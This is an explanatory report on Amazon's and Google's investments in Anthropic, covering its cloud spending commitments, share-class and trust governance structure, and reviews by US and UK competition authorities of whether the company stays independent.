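# Dario Amodei on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and whether the company stays independent

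## What Amazon and Google put in, and what they get back

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of language models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with others who had left OpenAI. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Amazon and Google are two of its largest outside shareholders. They also rent Anthropic the chips it uses to train its models, resell Claude to their cloud customers, and sell rival models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini. Amodei maintains that Anthropic remains independent despite these ties.

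Most of the money goes on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer has to pay for its next model before the current one has earned much. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave a stylised example in which a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion the next year, but the company spends $10 billion that year training the successor. The company therefore runs a loss even though each model is profitable. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 per cent of revenue a year later. Outside investors had to cover the gap, and companies that own data centres had both the cash and a commercial reason to do so.

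### Money paid and money promised

Amazon's early investments were convertible notes, which are loans that the holder may later exchange for shares at a set price. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023 and had lent $8 billion by the end of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it also bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock, half in each of two funding rounds, according to an Amazon quarterly report summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

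Google invested earlier. According to press reports, it first bought a stake for about $300 million in late 2022, then followed with rounds of up to $2 billion in October 2023 and about $1 billion in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026, with $10 billion payable immediately and the rest subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO).

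| Date | Investor | Promised | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2022 | Google | | About $300 million |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | Part of the $8 billion below |
| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | Part of Google's total below |
| January 2025 | Google | | About $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | Amazon | | $8 billion in convertible notes since 2023 |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion later | $10 billion by the end of June |
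| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion at once, up to $30 billion later | $10 billion at once |
| 20 November 2026 | Google | Counts towards the April promise | About $10 billion, at $83 a share |
| **After the IPO** | **Amazon** | **Up to $15 billion still available** | **About $18 billion in all** |
| **After the IPO** | **Google** | **Up to $10 billion still available** | **About $33 billion in all** |

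The totals paid come from *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which puts Google's payments before the IPO at about $23 billion. The rounds in the table account for about $13 billion of that. The other $10 billion probably also came from the April promise, because the outstanding part of that promise had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion by the time Anthropic filed for its IPO.

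Google had already promised Anthropic the money it spent at the IPO. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the purchase halved what Anthropic could still request under the April agreement, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic did get the cash sooner and without the agreement's conditions.

Anthropic can ask Google for the remaining funds until December 2030, provided it meets conditions in certain compute contracts and reaches targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months. Google may defer the funding that depends on revenue. Amazon's remaining $15 billion comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. The public cannot judge how demanding either test is, because the revenue targets and the capacity units are both blacked out in the contracts that Anthropic filed, according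 to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon's offer lapses 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to the Amazon report that *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes. If the IPO counts as one, the offer lapses in May 2029.

### The return flow

Anthropic pays much larger sums to Amazon and Google. Its final prospectus, the document that accompanied its IPO, lists minimum commitments for cloud spending of at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can leave either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

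Spread evenly over the contract terms, Anthropic's minimum payments come to $11 billion a year to Amazon and about $16.5 billion to Google, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). At that rate, Amazon can expect to receive as much in revenue as the $18 billion it has paid in after about 20 months, and Google can expect to match its $33 billion after two years. Over the full terms, Anthropic owes Amazon about six times what Amazon has invested, and owes Google nearly four times what Google has invested.

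These ratios need care because the payments are revenue, and Amazon and Google must build and power data centres to earn them. The payments are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since they fall due only as the capacity arrives. For Anthropic, the burden is heavy but bearable for now. The two minimums together average $27.5 billion a year, about 40 per cent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of $17 billion a quarter.

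Anthropic could end up spending much more than these minimums. In spring 2026 it signed for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, according to a funding announcement from GIC (2026), a Singaporean investor in the company. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs on the order of $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that rate Amazon's $11 billion minimum would pay for about one gigawatt of the five, so using all five would cost several times more. Anthropic has separately agreed to buy capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Google is only one of the suppliers in that deal, and Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of obligations.

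Much of this capacity runs on chips that the two investors design themselves, Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Both companies want an alternative to buying from Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the market, and a customer of Anthropic's size gives them income and a large-scale test of their chips. Anthropic says that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, matching each job to the hardware that suits it, though Amazon remains its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Using three kinds of chip makes Anthropic less dependent on any one design, but it does much less to reduce its dependence on Amazon and Google together, since they supply two of the three.

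Amazon and Google also get money back by selling Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which are stores where business customers buy through an account they already have. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue as 11 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024, 47 per cent in 2025 and about 44 per cent, or some $14.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. These figures include Microsoft's marketplace, and the coverage of the filing does not split them by provider, so they are an upper limit on sales through Amazon and Google. They also overstate what Anthropic keeps, because the company counts the customer's whole bill as revenue and records the provider's fee as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files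 For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites.

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through companies that sell competing products. That share has stopped climbing, which suggests that Anthropic's direct sales are now growing at least as fast as its sales through those companies. Amazon alone counts over 100,000 customers running Claude on its cloud.

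### What the stakes are worth

The final prospectus puts Amazon at 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google at 13.4 per cent, all of it in a class that generally carries no vote. Those percentages are calculated after the public offering and the private sale, but exclude the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing that the banks had bought all 147 million of those shares, which lowers each stake by less than a fifth of a percentage point. A preliminary filing had projected 14.7 and 13.7 per cent at an assumed price of $74 a share. At the actual price of $83, Google's $10 billion bought fewer shares, and Anthropic also enlarged the offering.

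At the IPO price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. Amazon's figure excludes most of its convertible notes, because its contract lets them convert only while its holding stays at or below 12 per cent. Amazon can waive this cap but chose not to. (Its 14.6 per cent stake exceeds the cap, presumably because the contract measures the cap against a wider count of shares than those outstanding.) If every note converted, Amazon would hold 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 per cent of the enlarged total, worth about $289 billion. The $18 billion that Amazon paid in bought both the shares and the notes, so it is fairer to compare it with the $289 billion.

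The notes are interest-free debt until they convert. At maturity, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. On those numbers, Amazon has more to gain from a valuable Anthropic than from charging it high rent. This gives Amazon a reason for restraint, but the reason would weaken if the share price fell or Amazon sold its stake.

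### The charge of circularity

Critics call such arrangements circular. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports more orders and a more valuable investment. If the supplier's own cash pays for the purchases, neither number is good evidence that anyone else wants the product. And if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the sales and the investment.

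A single customer, Anthropic, accounts for $110 billion, or about 19 per cent, of the roughly $578 billion in contracted future business that Amazon's cloud division reported at the end of September. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon also booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly on its Anthropic stock.

Another supplier, Broadcom, has gone further. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips, at 9 per cent interest in normal conditions. No cash changes hands, because Broadcom is lending Anthropic the price of Broadcom's own equipment. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a related structure in which a company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A bad year at Anthropic would therefore affect lenders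 who never invested in it.

Amazon and Google have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, which owes them at least $231 billion. Even if every invested dollar went back to them as rent, about $180 billion would have to come from customers or other investors, so it is wrong to say that the two companies are simply paying themselves. A weaker form of the charge is right, because the investments helped Anthropic sign contracts of this size, and Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available only as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under its contracts with Amazon.

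Amodei answered the charge at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he acknowledged that Anthropic had made some deals of this kind, though "not at the same scale as some other players". He argued that they help young companies, which lack the large sum a data centre needs before it earns anything. The vendor puts up money at the start, and the AI company pays back its share as revenue grows. "I don't think there's anything wrong with that in principle," he said. He saw a danger in stacking such deals until a company needs something like $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028 to meet them.

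Amodei also explained how Anthropic decides how much capacity to buy. Data centres take one to two years to build, so the company has to order capacity for 2027 before it knows that year's revenue. He called the range of possible revenues the "cone of uncertainty". A company that buys too little loses customers to competitors, and one that buys too much may go bankrupt. Its profit margins determine how large an error it can absorb. He said Anthropic wanted to be confident of coping even in a tenth-percentile scenario, one worse than nine out of ten possible outcomes.

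Two months later he quantified the risk for Patel. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, the annual rate would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. So Anthropic was planning for hundreds of billions of dollars instead, and accepting that it might have to turn some customers away.

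This has held up well so far as an account of solvency. In December 2025 Amodei did not know whether the next year's revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion, and by the third quarter of 2026 revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic owes all its suppliers about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO, which raised about $117 billion more, so for now it does not need Amazon's or Google's money to pay what it owes them.

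His comparison with "other players" has held up less well. He made it before Anthropic signed the Google and Amazon contracts of spring 2026, and the company's commitments to all suppliers have since reached roughly $900 billion, which is no longer modest. Because these commitments extend over many years, they do not by themselves exceed the limit he set.

The argument about timing also leaves out how a failed forecast would affect Anthropic's bargaining position. Anthropic would still owe the minimums, and it would have the most difficulty drawing Google's remaining $10 billion, because Google can defer that money when revenue misses the targets. Anthropic would then have to seek easier terms from companies that own its shares and compete with its products. After early 2027, it can cancel its contracts of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary on 90 days' notice. It has no such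 exit with Google before July 2033 or with Amazon before April 2036, while the forecasts Amodei describes extend one or two years ahead.

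## Amodei's case for independence, checked against the ownership documents

On 9 May 2024, at the Bloomberg Technology Summit, Amodei argued that Anthropic was freer with both Amazon and Google as partners than it would be with only one. "That independence and that choice", he said, "differentiates Anthropic from some of these other deals". He was referring to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products. It had also helped negotiate the return of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after the board dismissed him in November 2023, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Defends Partnerships With Amazon, Google* (2024) recounts.

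### Two partners instead of one

The argument is about bargaining power. A developer with one chip supplier must accept that supplier's terms or stop training models. With two, it can give its next order to whichever makes the better offer, and both suppliers know this. Having two investors also makes it harder for either to attach demands to its money.

Anthropic can play Amazon and Google against each other only where they want different things, and they want much the same from Anthropic. Both want its cloud spending, a large user for their own chips, a fee on each Claude subscription they sell and a rising Anthropic share price, and neither wants Claude to displace its own models. If Anthropic moved customers from the cloud marketplaces to direct sales, for instance, both companies would lose fees.

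Anthropic concedes part of this in the prospectus passages that Lichtenberg quotes. It warns that its cloud partners' overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The partners may put their own need for chips first, or the needs of Anthropic competitors they have also invested in. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms through their marketplaces. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, so these warnings are not evidence that Amazon or Google has done any of this, but they do show that having two partners has not removed the problem.

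Since 2024, Anthropic has signed long contracts with minimum payments to Amazon and Google, so it can now shop around only for capacity beyond those minimums. But it also has more suppliers. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all sell it chips or computing capacity. Zinner lists all four, including Microsoft, the cautionary example of 2024, among the companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately at the IPO.

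Amodei told the same audience that training a model cost about $100 million in 2024 and that he expected the figure to reach $100 billion. Few companies can build data centres on that scale, which is a reason to doubt that the list of suppliers could grow much longer. His claim of independence holds up when Anthropic is compared with a developer that has a single backer, but Anthropic still could not manage if it lost both Amazon and Google.

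### Shares without votes

The rest of the case concerns formal control, meaning legal power over a company through votes, board seats or vetoes. Anthropic sets it out in its preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Amodei had to sign as chief executive.

Neither Amazon nor Google has a seat on the board. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed its members shortly before the IPO:

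- Dario Amodei
- Daniela Amodei, his sister and Anthropic's president
- Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital
- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis
- one empty seat

At that time, investors who held voting preferred stock elected one director, apparently Razavi. The IPO moved that seat to the general shareholder vote, which the founders control, so outside investors lost the only seat they had the power to fill.

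Anthropic's stock now comes in five classes, which separate ownership from votes.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
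| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore cannot get votes by transferring its stock to a subsidiary, but an outsider who buys the stock can vote it. Because buyers receive ordinary shares, Amazon and Google can sell at the market price. While the founders' Class F share exists, such sales spread the other 49.9 per cent of the votes among more people and do not affect the founders' majority. If that share lapsed, the stock that Amazon and Google own today, 28 per cent of the total, could become a powerful block of votes for whoever bought it.

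Contracts also limit how much stock each company can hold. Press reports in 2025 put the ceiling on Google's stake at 15 per cent. A ceiling still applied at the IPO. Under its purchase agreement, Google would buy fewer shares if the full amount would take it past an ownership threshold, and would lend Anthropic the rest of the money. EconoTimes, which describes the clause, does not give the threshold. The clause did not limit how much Anthropic could owe Google.

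Amazon's 12 per cent limit on converting its notes is harder to reconcile with its 14.6 per cent stake. Lichtenberg reports both figures without explaining the difference, but the share counts are consistent with a limit based on a larger total than the shares outstanding. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 per cent of the roughly 13.3 billion outstanding, but would be 12 per cent of about 16.2 billion. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share implies some 18 billion shares, which must include stock not yet issued, such as shares promised to employees. If the contract counts some of that stock, Amazon probably converted as many notes at the IPO as the limit allowed.

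The limit does little to protect Anthropic, since Amazon can waive it. Full conversion would bring Amazon's stake to 23.6 per cent, but Amazon would still have no vote if the new shares were Class N, like the rest of its holding.

The documents support Amodei on formal control. But Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 either, and supplying OpenAI's money and computing capacity was still enough to give it a part in deciding who ran the company. Amazon and Google have similar contractual rights over Anthropic, covering when it can draw their money and which milestones it must reach first. Zinner fairly cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

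### What protects the safety mission

One of Anthropic's three legal safeguards for its mission is its status as a public benefit corporation. Its stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' returns, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This protects directors from investor lawsuits if they give up profit for safety, but it does not require them to put safety first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

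The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make sure the directors use this freedom. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, and one seat was empty at the IPO. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. Their single Class T share, which has no expiry date, lets them elect and remove four directors.

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees cannot set strategy or manage the company from day to day. They can give advice, but their real power is choosing directors, who can replace the chief executive. Before the IPO, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops suggests that this was meant to give the Trust time to object through its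 directors.

The third safeguard is Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told The Next Web that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The company's one Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. That is enough to elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose and to decide almost every other shareholder vote. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

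The founders needed the Class F share because they own fairly little of the company. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, a little under 2 per cent of the outstanding stock, and has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Class F share follows the Class A vote if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days.

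Even then, a hostile buyer would need time to take control of the board. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Listed American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders, which is why the arrangement appeals to Anthropic.

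### How strong the Trust is

The Trust's majority of four board seats out of seven is less secure than it appears. For one designated seat of the four, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct, according to a TechCrunch report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). So the Trust fully controls three seats, the founders control three, and the seventh goes to someone both the Trust and the committee accept or, failing that, to the employees' choice.

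Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the committee that can contest the Trust's choice. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has that power, and the company has used the exemption to put her on the committee.

Critics have also complained that the Trust was slow to use its power. When Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, directors chosen by the Trust held four of the seven seats. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. For those five months the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the Trust, which was designed to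 check Anthropic's management, left the casting vote with Amodei. The Trust has lately been quicker to add trustees. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

The choice of trustees has drawn criticism too. Anthropic describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Bernanke and Stubbs serve with Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. One answer is that trustees only need to recognise directors with good judgement, who can then hire specialists.

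That answer depends heavily on the trustees themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this might help preserve the mission, but that it also raised doubts about the trustees' independence. He found nothing explicit in the prospectus about who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general explicitly allows a safety committee to halt a release.

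Some legal scholars worry instead that trustees like these may be too independent. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of directors who chose their own successors and could overrule the company to protect the brand's social mission. According to Fortune (2026), the scholars use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that such guardians will harm investors and defeat their own purpose. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, but they must renew their terms every year, and they act only through directors who have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' interests.

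### Who can remove the Trust

The most serious criticism was that shareholders might be able to abolish the Trust. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and the threshold was reportedly 85 per cent of the votes. Outsiders could not check the terms because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. In early October 2026, loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the agreement. Rijo records that Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October, so the complaint about secrecy no longer stands.

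The 85 per cent rule may have been changed or replaced at the IPO. Mowshowitz, who went through the filing at length, describes a different route, by which the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Stokel-Walker also reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

If a threshold of 85 per cent of the general vote still applied, public shareholders could not reach it alone, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 per cent. The founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A vote. Their seven holdings of 240 million Class A shares each total roughly 1.7 billion, out of at most about 9.7 billion, so they would need the support of no more than about 64 per cent of the other Class A shares. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies,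 which would lower the figure slightly.

Under either rule, Amazon and Google cannot remove the Trust, and neither can anyone who buys their shares if the founders object. The structure protects Anthropic well against its large investors, the stock market and a hostile bidder. It leaves the founders in charge. The Trust is a check on them, but they can override it if the employees agree.

Employees may not be impartial. Unlike the trustees, many of them own Anthropic stock, and they lose their Class E votes if they leave for a competitor. At OpenAI in 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic's rules give its staff, but not its investors, a formal role in such a dispute. A supplier that threatened Anthropic's access to chips or money would also threaten the value of its employees'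 shares.

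## What competition authorities examined and decided

A shareholder without votes can still weaken competition if it is also the company's supplier, distributor and rival, as Amazon and Google are to Anthropic. It may learn the company's prices, finances and technical methods. It may reserve scarce chips for the company, leaving other developers waiting. It may also compete less hard, because it bears part of its rival's losses. If Google's Gemini took business worth $100 in profit from Claude, Google would lose about $13 of that gain through its 13.4 per cent stake in Anthropic, as well as cloud rent and marketplace fees.

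### The American study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency wanted to know how much influence the cloud companies had gained over the AI developers, and how the deals might affect competition.

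The resulting staff report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), reaches no conclusion on whether the deals were legal. It withholds the company names for most of its evidence to protect trade secrets. A practice that staff found in "at least one partnership" may therefore have occurred only in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with and advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one also barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model reached its partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its direct customers. If Anthropic accepted such a term, it would have been harder for the company to draw customers away from the cloud marketplaces.

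One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. After reading the companies' internal documents, FTC staff thought that several of them may regard the two as linked. One cloud company listed a large cloud spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. One also noted that it risked little, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money. According to public reports at the time, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, a small fraction of what it has since promised them.

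The most troubling evidence concerns sensitive information. At least one cloud company received its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another document discussed the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. At least one cloud company also tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' models, and used the figures in business decisions.

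At least one cloud company was already using what it learned as a distributor, according to the FTC's evidence. This supports the prospectus's warning about partners that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The evidence does not establish that Amazon or Google misused Anthropic's information.

There is less evidence that the stakes weakened the incentive to compete. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay twice for generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. But at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models caught up, and Amazon and Google have both kept developing theirs.

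One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of chip capacity. Large partners may have crowded these startups out, but chips were so scarce that year that some would have had to wait anyway.

The FTC released the report on 17 January 2025. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish it but dissented from the section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and advised reading that section "with tremendous skepticism", if at all. He still wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers as a way to blunt competition.

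Holyoak shared Ferguson's objections in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), but thought the evidence left "no doubt" that the three cloud companies play significant roles in shaping AI markets. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the report's release. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the report's significance uncertain that August.

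### Two British decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal under merger law only if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation", which has two main requirements.

- **Control.** The two companies must have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy, which can exist without any votes.
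- **Size.** In 2024, the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the two companies together had to account for at least 25 per cent of the supply of some product or service in the UK.

If a deal fails either requirement, the CMA has no jurisdiction over it and does not assess whether it harms competition. Both Anthropic partnerships fell outside its jurisdiction, but for different reasons.

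| Test | Amazon, 27 September 2024 | Google, 19 November 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material influence | Not decided | Not found |
| UK turnover above £70 million | Not met | Not met |
| 25 per cent share of supply | Not met | Not decided |
| Result | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |

The Amazon case covered the $4 billion Amazon had invested by March 2024, its supply of chips to Anthropic, its sale of Claude, and its right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that such arrangements could contribute to material influence in some circumstances. It did not rule on whether Amazon had material influence, which Amazon consistently denied, because Anthropic's UK business was so small that no ruling was needed.

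In Google's case the CMA did examine influence. Google had similar consultation rights under a side letter, a supplementary contract that it first signed with Anthropic in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry. It then reviewed a large volume of the two companies' internal documents and, in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), gave several reasons for finding no material influence:

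- Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director.
- Other investors held the same or similar consultation rights, and might want different things from Anthropic.
- Anthropic bought computing capacity from both Amazon and Google, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from a range of investors.
- The two companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.
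- None of the supply or funding agreements gave Google a veto over Anthropic's commercial decisions.

This is the best official evidence for Amodei's claim of independence, because the CMA could read documents that outsiders cannot. It also supports his argument for having two partners, since Amazon's presence was one reason Google lacked influence. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the finding on Google and called Anthropic "an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported. The CMA has never made the same finding about Amazon, and its reasoning about Google cannot simply be applied to Amazon, which was Anthropic's primary cloud provider.

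Before the decisions, the CMA heard opposing views on how much a minority stake matters. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that Amazon could not shape Anthropic's strategy with a minority stake and no exclusive rights. In a joint submission, Article 19 (2024), which campaigns for free expression, and other civil-society groups urged the CMA to learn from internet search. They argued that authorities had let Google build up a position there that would be slow and expensive to undo.

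### The search case and Google's stake

The American case against Google's search monopoly could have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones. The ruling did not concern Google's AI investments, but the Justice Department feared that Google would use AI to protect its monopoly, since people can ask a chatbot questions they would once have typed into a search engine. In November 2024 the department and a group of states proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its interests in rival AI companies, including Anthropic.

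Anthropic asked to take part in the case in February 2025. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, the company told the court that a forced, quick sale could depress its market value and make it harder to raise money. It said the main beneficiaries would be larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that Anthropic accused the government of risking the same harm to competition that it was trying to repair.

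The Justice Department opposed the request, arguing that Anthropic had applied too late and that Google adequately represented Anthropic's interests (MLex, *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention*, 2025). The argument about representation required only that both companies opposed the sale for similar reasons, which is compatible with the independence Anthropic stresses.

On 7 March 2025 the Department of Justice dropped the proposal. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explained that evidence gathered for the remedies hearing had revealed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department remained concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked that Google give advance notice of investments in them. It did not find that Google lacked influence over Anthropic.

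Anthropic opposed the notice requirement too. It argued that the requirement would be a "significant disincentive" to Google and would probably stop it from investing in smaller AI companies at all (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). Judge Mehta had already refused to let Anthropic intervene. He observed that neither company had indicated that Google wanted to invest again, so the harm Anthropic feared might never happen (MLex, 2025, *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case*). A year later, Google committed to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic.

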